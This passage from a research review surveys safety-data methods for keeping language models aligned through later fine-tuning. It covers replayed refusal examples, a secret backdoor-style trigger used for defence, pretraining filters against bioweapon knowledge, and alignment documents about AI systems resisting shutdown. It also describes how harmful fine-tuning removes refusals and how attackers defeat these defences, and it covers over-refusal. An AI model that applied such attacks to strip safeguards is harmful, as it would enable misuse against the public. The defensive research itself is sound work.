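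*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses a much simpler criterion. It keeps only preference pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one, as labeled by GPT-4o-mini. Of 92,840 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, 10,931 (11.8%) passed. GPT-4o-mini labeled 82.2% of the preferred responses in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF safe. A developer can therefore discard most of a preference dataset before using any elaborate algorithm, although these percentages depend on the labeling model's standard of safety.

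DOG-DPO, the most thoroughly tested of the 2026 selectors, chooses preference pairs for variety. It represents each pair by the difference between the model's internal vectors for the preferred and the rejected response. Pairs with nearly the same difference teach the model nearly the same thing. The method measures a set's variety by the determinant of the matrix of similarities between its pairs, and a higher determinant means less duplication. For two pairs of equal strength with similarity k, the determinant is 1 − k², which is 0.19 for near-duplicates with k = 0.9 and 0.99 for very different pairs with k = 0.1.

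DOG-DPO can also give extra weight to pairs with large differences between the two responses. A small extra weight helped, but when Zhang, Nian and colleagues selected pairs by the size of the difference alone, one attack's success rate rose from 2.9% to 21.4% and another's from 10.5% to 25.5%. Individually strong pairs can thus protect poorly if they all teach the same distinction. The main experiments measured safety only right after training, so they don't show whether a more varied set also withstands harmful fine-tuning.

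## Safety examples mixed into the later fine-tuning

Pharmacist and DOG-DPO choose safety data before anyone adapts the model. A company that runs the later fine-tuning can also mix safety examples into the user's data, so the model trains on refusals while it learns the new task. This technique, called replay, comes from continual learning, which studies how to train one model on several tasks in turn without losing its ability at the earlier ones.

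Replay works only if the defender controls the later training. It can protect a fine-tuning service or a careful user of an open model, but an attacker with a copy of the weights can leave the safety examples out.

### A few hundred examples among 20,000

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) introduced the simplest form of replay, which later papers call SafeInstr. They took 2,000 questions from Anthropic's red-teaming data and had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn them into instructions and write safe responses, most of which were refusals. They mixed 100 to 2,000 of these examples with 20,000 Alpaca instructions and trained LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and Falcon-7B on the mixture.

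In a manual check, LLaMA-7B fine-tuned without safety examples gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 100 safety examples made its responses less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000 made them much less harmful. Its general ability hardly changed. On BoolQ, a reading-comprehension test, it scored 77.2% without safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

That test did not detect that the safety examples could also make the model too cautious. With 2,000 safety examples, the model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts from XSTest, which contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill weeds. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few harmless prompts of this kind.

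The form of the safety prompts also mattered. A model trained on the prompts in their original question form ("How do I ...?") complied with malicious instructions ("Write a guide to ...") more often than a model trained on prompts phrased as instructions. Refusals generalised to new subjects more easily than to new phrasing.

None of the three models had earlier safety training, so the experiment does not test whether replay preserves an aligned model's safety behavior. It does show that a model can learn to refuse while it learns other things.

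### Linking refusals to a secret prompt

With SafeInstr, the safety examples and the user's harmful examples train the model to respond in opposite ways to the same kind of prompt. Backdoor Enhanced Alignment separates the two by having the provider put a secret string in front of every safety example it mixes in. Once the model is in use, the provider adds the same string to each incoming request without showing it to the user. The model has learned to refuse harmful requests that follow the string, while the user's harmful examples have trained it only on prompts without it.

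Backdoor Enhanced Alignment uses a trigger to preserve refusals, but attackers can use the same mechanism for harmful behaviour. In Qi and colleagues' tests of recovery examples, harmful behaviour tied to a secret trigger phrase was much harder to prevent than ordinary harmful behaviour.

The protection lasts only as long as the provider serves the model and keeps the string secret. An attacker who learned the string could put it in front of harmful examples. The string also accompanies harmless requests, so a model that learned to refuse whenever it saw the string would refuse those too. The provider therefore has to test for over-refusal with the string in place.

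### Refusals spread over harm categories

SafeInstr picks its examples at random. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, from October 2025, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft looked for better ones among the 2,483 examples in Bianchi and colleagues' published collection. Their method, behaviour-aware sampling, first uses a classifier to sort the examples into four types, according to whether the prompt is harmful and whether the response refuses. The researchers added 50 examples of one type at a time to 20,000 Alpaca instructions. Refusals of harmful prompts made the trained model safer than did safe but compliant answers to harmful prompts or either kind of response to harmless ones.

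The method then spreads its choice over the harm categories. The stratified version draws the same number of refusals from each category at random. The prototypical version picks the most typical ones. For a category j with examples Dⱼ, it calculates the average vector

v̄ⱼ = (1/|Dⱼ|) Σ E(d),

where E(d) is the vector of example d and the sum covers all examples in the category. It then keeps the refusals with the highest cosine similarity to v̄ⱼ.

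The main experiments used Llama-2-7B. The table shows how often attacks from SALAD-Bench, a large safety test, succeeded after fine-tuning. Without safety examples, about 58% of the attacks succeeded.

| Safety examples added | 50 | 100 | 150 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.7% | 38.7% | 27.4% | 14.4% | 8.7% | 7.1% |
| Equal numbers per category | 49.5% | 37.1% | 23.4% | 13.3% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
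| Equal numbers, refusals only | 46.9% | 31.4% | 20.4% | 11.9% | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| Most typical refusals | 46.3% | 27.3% | 21.2% | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.7% |

Selection helped most between 100 and 150 examples. At 150, balanced refusals beat random examples by 7 points, about as much as adding 50 more random examples would have gained. At 1,000, the advantage was less than a point. A developer who has plenty of safety data and can train on it gains little from selection.

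The abstract claims a 41% reduction in harmfulness with 0.05% additional data. The 41% matches the result for a variant that compares candidates with labelled BeaverTails examples. With 100 added examples, this variant lowered the average harm score from 2.37 to 1.39 on a scale from 0 to 4. But 100 examples are 0.5% of 20,000, so the abstract's 0.05% is probably an error. Adding 100 randomly selected examples lowered the score to 1.84, more than half of the variant's reduction.

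Stratified refusals also beat random examples on four other models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where the harm score with 100 examples was 0.70, compared with 0.83 for random examples. In a separate test with BeaverTails, GPT-4o mini wrote refusals to about 3,000 prompts whose original answers were unsafe, for about 70 cents. These refusals protected the model better than random safe pairs from the dataset at every sample size. The two sets also differed in their prompts, since many of the safe pairs have harmless questions.

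Larger safety sets came with more over-refusal even when their examples were carefully selected. Small, selected sets therefore have the advantage of causing less of it, which attack success rates do not measure. All these experiments used harmless data for the later fine-tuning, so they do not show how well the selected refusals would withstand harmful fine-tuning.

### Refusals that the model lacks

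An aligned model already refuses many of the prompts in a safety dataset, so training on those may add little. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on three chat models. They sent each model harmful prompts from Aegis, a public safety dataset, and separated the prompts it refused from those it answered unsafely. They then trained the model on each group separately, using the same one-sentence refusal as the target for every prompt so that the wording of the refusals could not explain any difference. All three models ended up safer when trained on the prompts they had answered unsafely than when trained on those they had refused.

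DataRx replaces this two-way split with a score. It starts from 100 refusals and 100 harmful answers to the same kinds of prompt and averages the model's internal vectors for each group, layer by layer. For an example d, the refusal score at layer l is

sₗ(d) = cos(hₗ(d), rₗ) − cos(hₗ(d), cₗ),

where hₗ(d) is the example's vector, rₗ the average for refusals and cₗ the average for harmful answers. R(d) is the mean of this score over all layers. The method then lets the model answer each safety prompt x itself and ranks the examples by

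R(x, reference response) − R(x, the model's own response).

An example's rank depends on the reference response's score minus the score of the model's own response. One BeaverTails prompt asks how to deface Mount Rushmore. The reference response is a refusal that scores 0.140, and the model's own response scores −0.100, so the example gets 0.240 and ranks near the top. For a prompt about robbing the Louvre, the reference response scores 0.148, but the model already refuses with a score of 0.172, so the example gets −0.024 and ranks near the bottom.

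The comparison uses only the model and the safety data, not the user's task, so a provider can rank the examples once for each model and reuse the ranking for every customer.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the three models on seven harmless tasks, including mathematics, medical questions, programming and translation. They added one safety example for every 100 task examples, or about 70 to 100 in total. The table shows the attack success rate averaged over the seven tasks and three sets of harmful prompts. "Balanced refusals" is the stratified method from *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*. The rewritten examples are random safety examples that Llama-2-13B adapted to the format and style of the task.

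| Safety source and selection | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety data | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, longest responses | 50.2% | 56.7% | 86.4% |
| BeaverTails, rewritten | 20.5% | 17.7% | 72.6% |
| BeaverTails, balanced refusals | 27.9% | 22.7% | 71.7% |
| BeaverTails, DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
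| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, longest responses | 53.7% | 57.3% | 83.1% |
| Aegis, rewritten | 6.1% | 9.6% | 30.1% |
| Aegis, balanced refusals | 6.0% | 5.7% | 32.9% |
| Aegis, DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

Adding random BeaverTails examples made all three models less safe than adding no safety data, probably because the dataset mixes safe and unsafe answers. In one of the lowest-ranked examples, the supposedly safe response goes along with a request to slip an insect into someone's food. About a hundred such examples can weaken a model's safety the way a small harmful dataset does, so a provider that samples BeaverTails at random could make its model less safe.

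The abstract reports a drop on Llama-3 from 59.2% with this random sample to 13.7% with DataRx. But DataRx selects only from refusals of harmful prompts, so most of the drop may come from discarding everything else. Balanced refusals go through the same filter and are a fairer comparison. DataRx did 9 to 14 points better than they did with BeaverTails but only 1 to 3 points better with Aegis, where even the random sample worked well.

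A further test used only one half of the score. Ranking by the reference response alone gave a rate 0.9 to 5.1 points higher than ranking by the difference, for every combination of model and dataset. Checking the model's own answer therefore helps, but much less than the main comparison suggests.

Some of the paper's figures need checking. A later table gives a rate of 17.2% for DataRx with BeaverTails on Llama-3, not 13.7%. On both Llama-3 and Qwen, six of the seven task accuracies for DataRx are identical to the second decimal for BeaverTails and Aegis. Two different training sets are unlikely to produce this by chance, so the claim that DataRx preserves task performance is less certain than the safety results. The researchers report that safer models generally refused more harmless prompts from XSTest.

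### Relevant and varied examples

DataRx ranks each example separately, so its best 100 could all teach nearly the same refusal. *SPARD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, ICML) instead chooses the set as a whole. It uses a determinantal point process, which gives each set a probability proportional to the determinant of its similarity matrix. DOG-DPO uses the same determinant, which is 1 − s² for two examples with similarity s.

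SPARD adds relevance to the fine-tuning data. The relevance qᵢ of a safety example is its highest cosine similarity to any example in the user's set. The probability of choosing a set C is then proportional to

det(L_C) · Πᵢ qᵢ^(2β),

where L_C is the similarity matrix of the set, the product covers its members, and β determines how much relevance counts. Chen and colleagues set β to 4, because 69% of the candidates in one test had a relevance above 0.9 and a weaker weighting would hardly have distinguished them.

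A pair of near-duplicates with s = 0.9 and a relevance of 0.95 each has a value of 0.95¹⁶ × 0.19 = 0.084. A more varied pair with s = 0.2 and a relevance of 0.90 each has a value of 0.90¹⁶ × 0.96 = 0.178, so SPARD ranks it higher. If the varied examples had a relevance of 0.85, their value would be only 0.071, and SPARD would rank them below the near-duplicates. There are far too many possible sets to check them all, so the algorithm builds one by repeatedly adding the example that increases the value most.

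SPARD also changes how training uses the chosen examples. After each ordinary step on the user's data, it measures the loss ℓ on a safety example. If ℓ is at or below a threshold τ, training continues. Otherwise, the algorithm moves the weights against the safety gradient g:

θ ← θ − min((ℓ − τ)/‖g‖², η) · g.

A small step of size a against g lowers the loss by about a‖g‖², so a step of size (ℓ − τ)/‖g‖² would bring the loss back to the threshold. The researchers call this a safety projection because, under a linear approximation of the loss, it moves the weights to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. The cap η prevents very large corrections.

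In the reported settings, τ is 0.2 and the cap η equals the ordinary learning rate, 0.00005. With a loss of 0.5 and ‖g‖² = 4, a full projection would need a step of (0.5 − 0.2)/4 = 0.075, which is 1,500 times the cap. So unless the code rescales the gradient, most corrections are ordinary small training steps on a safety example, which the algorithm skips when the model already does well. SPARD still differs from SafeInstr because it can use a whole step for one safety example, while SafeInstr's safety examples make up only 3% of the training data.

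Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on GSM8K, adding harmful examples equal to 10% of the task data. Safety examples made up 3% of the fine-tuning data. The table averages results over four attacks, each with harmful examples from a different dataset. A response counts as harmful if it scores at least 3 out of 5. PTST adds a safety prompt after fine-tuning but uses no safety examples. Lisa alternates between training on task data and safety data, and limits how far the weights can move in each phase. SafeGrad removes the part of the task gradient that conflicts with safety.

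| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, harmful rate | Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy | Llama-3.2-3B, harmful rate | Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 19.0% | 77.7% | 30.6% | 62.3% |
| No defence | 87.9% | 86.8% | 91.4% | 72.3% |
| PTST | 74.6% | 85.1% | 79.5% | 73.8% |
| SafeInstr | 73.6% | 86.3% | 82.0% | 72.2% |
| Lisa | 19.1% | 78.5% | 24.2% | 65.0% |
| SafeGrad | 30.2% | 85.7% | 71.8% | 64.3% |
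| SPARD | 9.5% | 85.8% | 12.1% | 71.2% |

SPARD made both models safer than they had been before fine-tuning and kept nearly all of the gain in mathematics. Qwen fine-tuned with Lisa was almost as safe as the original model but learned little of the task. Fine-tuning took 8% longer with SPARD than without a defence, and 54% longer with SafeGrad.

The test favours methods that train on safety examples, because the safety examples, the harmful examples and the test prompts come from separate parts of the same four datasets. A model may refuse unfamiliar kinds of request less reliably. The main evaluation measures only harmfulness and task accuracy, so a harmfulness rate below the original model's could partly result from over-refusal.

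Without the cap, the average harmful rate on Qwen fell further, to 5.0%, but accuracy dropped to 81.9%. In a test with BeaverTails as the attack, a 3% to 5% share of safety examples worked best, and larger shares brought no further improvement.

### Remembering the aligned model's predictions

SPARD starts from chat models whose original safety data are not public. Alssum and colleagues aligned their own models, so they could replay examples from the same data they had used to train the models to refuse. Their alignment set has 10,000 examples from WildJailbreak, a public safety dataset. Half are harmful prompts with detailed refusals, and half are harmless prompts that look harmful, which they included to prevent over-refusal. During later fine-tuning, they replayed safety examples equal to 5% of the task data, or 250 examples for GSM8K and SST2 and 500 for a programming task.

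They compared several continual-learning methods. The one they recommend, Dark Experience Replay (DER), stores each safety prompt x together with the aligned model's logits z, the raw scores from which it calculates the probability of every possible next token. Training minimises

L_user + λ · E‖f(x) − z‖²,

where L_user is the ordinary loss on the user's data, f(x) stands for the current model's logits, and λ sets the weight of the safety term. A stored refusal records only the tokens that appear in it. The logits also record how likely the aligned model found every alternative, so the same example constrains the new model more tightly.

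A-GEM uses the safety examples only to check task gradients. If a gradient would increase the loss on those examples, A-GEM removes the conflicting part. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) needs no safety examples at this stage. It keeps the model's internal vectors for the user's own examples close to those the aligned model produces.

Fine-tuning on harmless GSM8K data alone raised the aligned Llama-2-7B's attack success rate to 66.0%. With DER, the rate after the same fine-tuning was 0.5%, and accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 24.8% to 22.0%. The rate was still 44.8% with Elastic Weight Consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that matter for safety but replays no examples.

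The next table shows the results when 10% of the later fine-tuning data were harmful. The refusal rates are averages over three sets of harmless prompts that look harmful, and the other rates are averages over three sets of harmful prompts.

| Method | Attack success: GSM8K / SST2 / code | Harmless prompts refused: GSM8K / SST2 / code |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.7 / 78.3 / 86.9% | 1.3 / 1.0 / 0.9% |
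| SafeInstr | 5.8 / 6.4 / 7.2% | not reported |
| A-GEM | 16.6 / 15.0 / 6.8% | not reported |
| Lisa | 1.8 / 6.6 / 1.2% | 18.0 / 8.5 / 23.5% |
| DER | 2.3 / 5.9 / 1.7% | 14.4 / 8.9 / 16.1% |
| LwF | 2.7 / 2.1 / 4.3% | 3.0 / 1.4 / 2.1% |

DER beat SafeInstr on every task, but by at most 5.5 points, so most of the protection came from replay itself. When harmful examples made up 30% of the GSM8K data, DER still kept the attack success rate to 4.8%. At a 10% share, cutting the replayed examples from 250 to 50 raised the rate only from 2.3% to 3.5%. On Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B, DER lowered the rate from around 80% to 7.1% and 4.0%, respectively.

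LwF looks like the best compromise in the table, but its attack success rates on all three tasks are identical to those reported for harmless fine-tuning, which could be a copying error. Either way, a provider should not rely on LwF to withstand an attack, because its attack success rate on GSM8K jumped to 55.6% when 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful.

The methods' over-refusal rates are high, given that half of their alignment set was harmless prompts. A likely reason is that DER's memory, as described, holds only harmful prompts with refusals, so later fine-tuning trains the model to refuse these prompts but not to answer the harmless lookalikes. Replaying both halves of the alignment set would be an obvious way to reduce over-refusal without collecting new data.

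SafeInstr did far better in Alssum and colleagues' tests than in Chen and colleagues', where the harmful rate on GSM8K was still 73.6% for Qwen and 82.0% for Llama. Both studies added 10% harmful data and found rates above 75% without a defence, so a stricter judge cannot explain much of the difference. Alssum and colleagues replayed a larger share of safety examples and trained for three epochs instead of ten. They also replayed the model's original safety data, whereas Chen and colleagues had to use substitutes, some of which used BeaverTails' own safe responses. This difference fits the earlier theoretical result that substitutes protect less well as they become less similar to the original data. A provider that aligned its own model has an advantage over one that fine-tunes somebody else's, because it can replay the original safety data.

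### Filtering the user's data

Safety examples can also serve as a reference for judging the user's data. SEAL uses them to rank the user's examples. Safety Optimal Transport compares the user's data as a whole with a safe reference set. Gradient-based selection, as in Bach and colleagues' work, can leave out harmless examples that would change the model too strongly.

Filtering adds no examples to the training data, so it avoids the over-refusal that extra refusals can cause. But it removes some of the user's examples, and it can only select from the data the user supplied. A provider can combine the two approaches by filtering out the worst examples and replaying refusals alongside the rest.

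### Near or distant examples

SPARD prioritizes relevant examples, which seems to contradict Hsiung and colleagues' recommendation to use alignment-stage safety data unlike the later task. Timing could explain the difference. Alignment comes before fine-tuning, so later training on similar material may overwrite what the model learned. In replay, the model trains on safety and harmful examples together, and a refusal that resembles a harmful example can directly counteract that example's effect.

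Chen and colleagues tested different selections of safety examples on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with and without the safety projection. The table gives the average harmful rate over the four attacks. The figure for random selection without projection is their SafeInstr result.

| Safety examples | Without projection | With projection |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.6% | 15.9% |
| Most similar | 74.6% | 16.5% |
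| Least similar | 82.1% | 58.8% |
| Relevant and varied (SPARD) | 74.9% | 9.5% |

The most similar examples did no better than random ones in either column. The least similar ones did much worse with the projection, so a provider should avoid them. SPARD's selection helped only when combined with the projection, where it beat random selection by 6.4 points. Variety must account for much of that gain, since similarity alone brought none.

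Chen and colleagues measured relevance as similarity to the whole fine-tuning set, including its harmful examples. A safety example about fraud will usually be closer to a harmful example about fraud than to a school mathematics problem, and their plot shows the most similar safety examples clustering around the attack data. Their results therefore concern closeness to the attack, while Hsiung and colleagues' advice is mostly about closeness to the user's task. If the user's data contained nothing harmful, SPARD could compare safety examples only with the task, and the benefit might disappear.

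The timing explanation also fits poorly with Liu and colleagues' results. Distant examples from BeaverTails failed even at the alignment stage, where distance should have helped under that explanation. SPARD's candidates also include BeaverTails responses, so candidate quality may explain the failure at both stages.

DataRx also casts doubt on whether replay needs examples close to the task, since it ignores the task and still had the lowest average rate on all three models. Matching the task's format may matter more than matching its subject. With Aegis, rewriting random safety examples in the style of the task lowered the attack success rate by 1.4 points on Llama-3, 4.2 on Qwen and 7.6 on Mistral. This agrees with Bianchi and colleagues' finding that refusals learned from questions carried over less well to instructions. However, Llama-2-13B, which did the rewriting, may also have improved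 weak responses, so the gain may not come from format alone.

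## Safety data in pretraining

Replay cannot protect a downloadable model from an attacker, so its developer has to act before release. Some researchers intervene before the alignment stage by changing the pretraining text. They may remove documents that contain dangerous knowledge, or add and rewrite text to show safe behaviour. They can add such text throughout pretraining or only in midtraining, a shorter late phase with selected data. According to the compression account, the effects of safety data should be harder to undo when the data is introduced earlier and there is more of it. In experiments so far, however, removing dangerous knowledge has withstood harmful fine-tuning much better than adding examples of safe behaviour.

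### Removing dangerous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build models that know little about biological weapons by filtering the pretraining data in two stages. A program first searches every document for technical terms that a language model extracted from papers on the subject. About 92% of the documents contain too few of these terms to need a closer look and go straight into the training set. A small classifier then selects which of the remaining documents to remove. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

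To be cautious, the researchers removed the 8.4% of documents in the main pretraining text that the term search had flagged. For one version of the model, they used the classifier on the last 50 billion tokens, and it kept about half of the flagged documents there.

They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter. They then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, they dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer choices alone. On the remaining 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered models scored 34% to 35%. Random guessing would score 25%. Scores on general tests hardly changed.

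O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, using 305 million tokens of text on the removed subjects. They report that the models resisted this training for all 10,000 steps, whereas earlier defences usually failed within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not bring the knowledge back either, but it quickly undid Circuit Breaking, a defence applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal vectors for harmful material.

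Ten thousand steps is still a modest amount of training. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and the researchers concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests, which cover harmless stand-ins for the real subject, cost more than $200,000.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. When the researchers gave the filtered models a question about a biology paper along with its abstract, the models answered well. Adding Circuit Breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstract with the questions. A model that can search the web could therefore find much of what the filter removed, although a person could run the same search without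 the model.

A model may also infer the missing facts from those that remain. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Safe Data*, using an invented world of drugs and their effects. They removed every statement that named a drug as a way to cause a harmful effect, but kept warnings a patient might need that a drug has that effect. After benign fine-tuning, the model still complied with 43% of requests for a way to harm someone. Removing all mention of harmful effects reduced compliance to nearly zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%. The model had only 135 million parameters, and a larger one might be better at such inferences.

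Two later studies used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed single tokens instead of whole documents, which preserved more of the models' other abilities. Token filtering was more effective in larger models, and the largest needed 7,000 times as much compute to learn medicine. *DETER* (2026) actively suppresses medical knowledge during pretraining. In models of about half a billion and one billion parameters, restoring the original fit to medical text took much more fine-tuning than after token or document filtering. On medical tasks, however, the advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of the fine-tuning attack.

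### Missing knowledge and learned refusal

An attacker who wants knowledge that a model never learned must find accurate material and train the model on it. If the model has learned the knowledge but refuses to share it, the attacker only has to change how it responds. Ten harmful examples were enough to do this to GPT-3.5 Turbo, because it had already learned the answers to harmful requests beyond those ten.

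Filtering pretraining data suits specialised technical fields, such as work with dangerous pathogens, where the facts are precise and appear in a small share of documents. It cannot prevent abuse or harassment, because a model that writes fluent English can write a threatening message, and removing any particular set of documents would not take away that ability. Much fraud also needs only ordinary persuasive writing.

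O'Brien and colleagues found evidence for this distinction in two 1.7-billion-parameter models from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). One was trained on ordinary web text and the other on text filtered to remove toxic and generally harmful content. Versions of the filtered model resisted fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful examples only slightly better than versions of the unfiltered one. The filtered versions were also easier to manipulate with a prompt containing several examples of harmful answers.

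A model without dangerous knowledge may still respond to a request for a dangerous procedure with a confident but useless one. A judge that checks for compliance would score this as a failure, while a knowledge test would score the model as a success. The results on WMDP-Bio therefore can't be compared with harmful rates, especially since O'Brien and colleagues' own models had no instruction training and answered only test questions.

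Filtering a subject out of the training data need not prevent a model from learning to refuse requests about it. Rathi and Radford report that models can still learn aligned behaviour on the filtered subject, so a developer can use both filtering and refusal training.

### Safe behaviour throughout pretraining

Maini and colleagues also tried to make refusals last longer. They scored web text for harm from 0 to 5 and rewrote passages with scores of 1 to 3 to give context and explain the dangers. In one example, the caption of a postcard showing a lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. They turned the worst passages into dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request and explains why, then turned those dialogues into educational articles about ethics.

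After pretraining, all the models received instruction training that included refusals, followed by benign fine-tuning on GSM8K. The table shows how often attacks succeeded after the GSM8K fine-tuning. Each row from the third onwards adds something to the row above.

| Pretraining text | Attack success after GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Unchanged web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten passages | 33.6% |
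| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Plus educational articles | 20.0% |
| Plus tags on harmful passages | about 8% |

Before the mathematics training, all the aligned models had low rates. Maini and colleagues describe them as near zero, but also report that the rate for the model trained on unchanged text nearly quadrupled, which implies that it started at around 10%.

Training only on the safest text made the model less safe after fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model cannot learn how to respond to harmful material if its training data contains none. In biology, by contrast, less knowledge of the subject made the model safer.

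The tags in the last row are markers placed at random positions inside harmful passages. As the model generates text, a decoding method called SafeBeam discards continuations that are likely to lead to a marker. Li and colleagues point out that the tags are much less effective without SafeBeam. Anyone who downloads the model can replace SafeBeam with a different decoding method.

### Timing and amount

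The table doesn't show that safety data work better in pretraining than in the alignment stage, because the safer models also saw far more safety data. The tags allow a closer comparison. When Maini and colleagues introduced them only during instruction training, the attack success rate after fine-tuning on GSM8K was about 30%, compared with about 8% when the tags were already in the pretraining text. But pretraining also supplied many more tagged passages, so either the amount or the timing could explain the gap. A fair test would give two copies of a model the same safety documents, one during pretraining and the other afterwards.

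The best time to introduce safety data during pretraining can depend on the decoding method. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varied this timing and then fine-tuned the models on harmless mathematics. With ordinary decoding, the models best retained their safety when the data was introduced after 20% or 60% of pretraining. With SafeBeam decoding, including the data from the start worked best.

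Li and colleagues tested a different kind of safety data. They inserted a short verdict on whether the passage was safe after every hundred words or so of pretraining text, and ended the text after an unsafe passage. The model learns to judge its own writing in the same way and to stop when the verdict is "unsafe". They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of this text and kept using the verdicts in the alignment stage. A comparison model learned them only in the alignment stage. Both models withstood benign fine-tuning, but harmful fine-tuning quickly erased the behaviour in the comparison model. Here too, the model that did better had trained on far more of the safety data.

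Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Maini and colleagues' released model on harmful examples. The attack success rate rose above 75% for both this model and one with ordinary pretraining and alignment. With SafeBeam, the rate for Maini and colleagues' model was still above 60%. The large improvement seen after mathematics training did not occur under a deliberate attack.

Their own model reached only 7% after harmful fine-tuning, but they had mixed about 30 of its original instruction examples into the harmful data and started every response with the marker that opens a verdict. Both measures require a provider that controls the fine-tuning and the finished model. Without them, the rate rose from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning and from 0% to 20.8% after benign fine-tuning. For a downloadable model, the verdicts learned in pretraining therefore offered almost no protection against an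 attacker.

### Alignment text in a late phase

Other researchers add documents about how an AI system ought to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, generated stories, articles and papers in which AI systems face a temptation, such as avoiding shutdown, and act well. These made up about 1% of the pretraining text for a model of 6.9 billion parameters. This model and one pretrained without the added documents then received the same supervised and preference training, and were tested on similar situations with a choice between two actions. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained with the documents chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the other model.

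Adding the alignment documents late still gave most of this benefit. In a separate comparison, the rate was 13.2% when the documents were spread throughout pretraining and 15.2% when the model saw them only in an extra billion tokens at the end. The late version used about a tenth as many documents.

The evidence that the effect survives later fine-tuning is weak. Tice and colleagues trained the aligned models on a further 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models' choices stayed about the same, but so did those of models trained without the added documents, so this training was too mild to show whether the documents offer any protection. In a harsher test, they fine-tuned the models on narrow sets of bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. All the models then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects too, and the alignment documents brought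 no consistent benefit.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) show in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that a small amount of contrary fine-tuning data can largely override midtraining. Their models assign crews to trading ships in an invented world, either by a charter of fair rules or by the lowest price. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of midtraining documents about the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the lowest price agreed. In new cases where they conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the fine-tuning examples favoured price over the charter, that rate fell to 13%.

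The other 98% of the examples were consistent with both motives, so only those 164 distinguished between them. More midtraining did not remove this sensitivity. In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change. The task did not involve refusing harmful requests, and most conditions had only one training run, but the result gives little reason to expect midtraining to withstand an attack.

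Results from companies are mixed. The gains reported in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* lasted through reinforcement learning, but Baines and colleagues report that OpenAI researchers found the effects of midtraining tended to disappear when they trained models to reason.

### Cost and reversibility

Testing a change to the pretraining text takes much more computation than testing a change to alignment-stage data. Each of Tice and colleagues' full training runs took about 20,000 processor hours on Nvidia H100 chips, while their preference training took 30 processor hours (five hours on six newer processors). Developers can compare dozens of preference datasets, but few can afford to pretrain dozens of models.

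Adding documents at the end takes far less compute. If compute is proportional to the number of tokens, an extra billion tokens after 550 billion would take under 40 H100 hours, not counting the work of writing the documents. A developer who dislikes the result can also return to a copy of the model saved before this phase, just as with alignment-stage data.

If a pretraining filter removes useful documents, the developer can train the model on them later. Missing dangerous documents is harder to correct, because the model has already learned from them and the developer must either pretrain again or try to suppress the knowledge with methods that fine-tuning can undo. Filtering also deprives legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers, of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that hosts its own model could give trusted users access to the missing material through a database,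 since the model can still use information supplied in a prompt.

The costs of alignment in pretraining also fall only on the company that pretrains the model. A company that adapts someone else's pretrained model cannot filter the text that model learned from. It can add documents in a late phase or improve the alignment-stage data, but it cannot remove what the model has already learned.

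## How far the measurements can be trusted

Many comparisons of safety data use one training run per dataset and a few hundred test prompts. A gap of a few points between two models may therefore come from chance, the judge or the choice of prompts rather than the safety data.

### One dataset in four roles

Liu and colleagues' tests of Pharmacist are the clearest case of circular evaluation. BeaverTails supplied the safety examples, the harmful examples for the later fine-tuning, the 1,000 test prompts and the labels used to train the judge. Other studies share parts of this design. The VAA experiments used BeaverTails safety data and the BeaverTails judge, and *Representation Noising* used the dataset to train, attack and test its defence.

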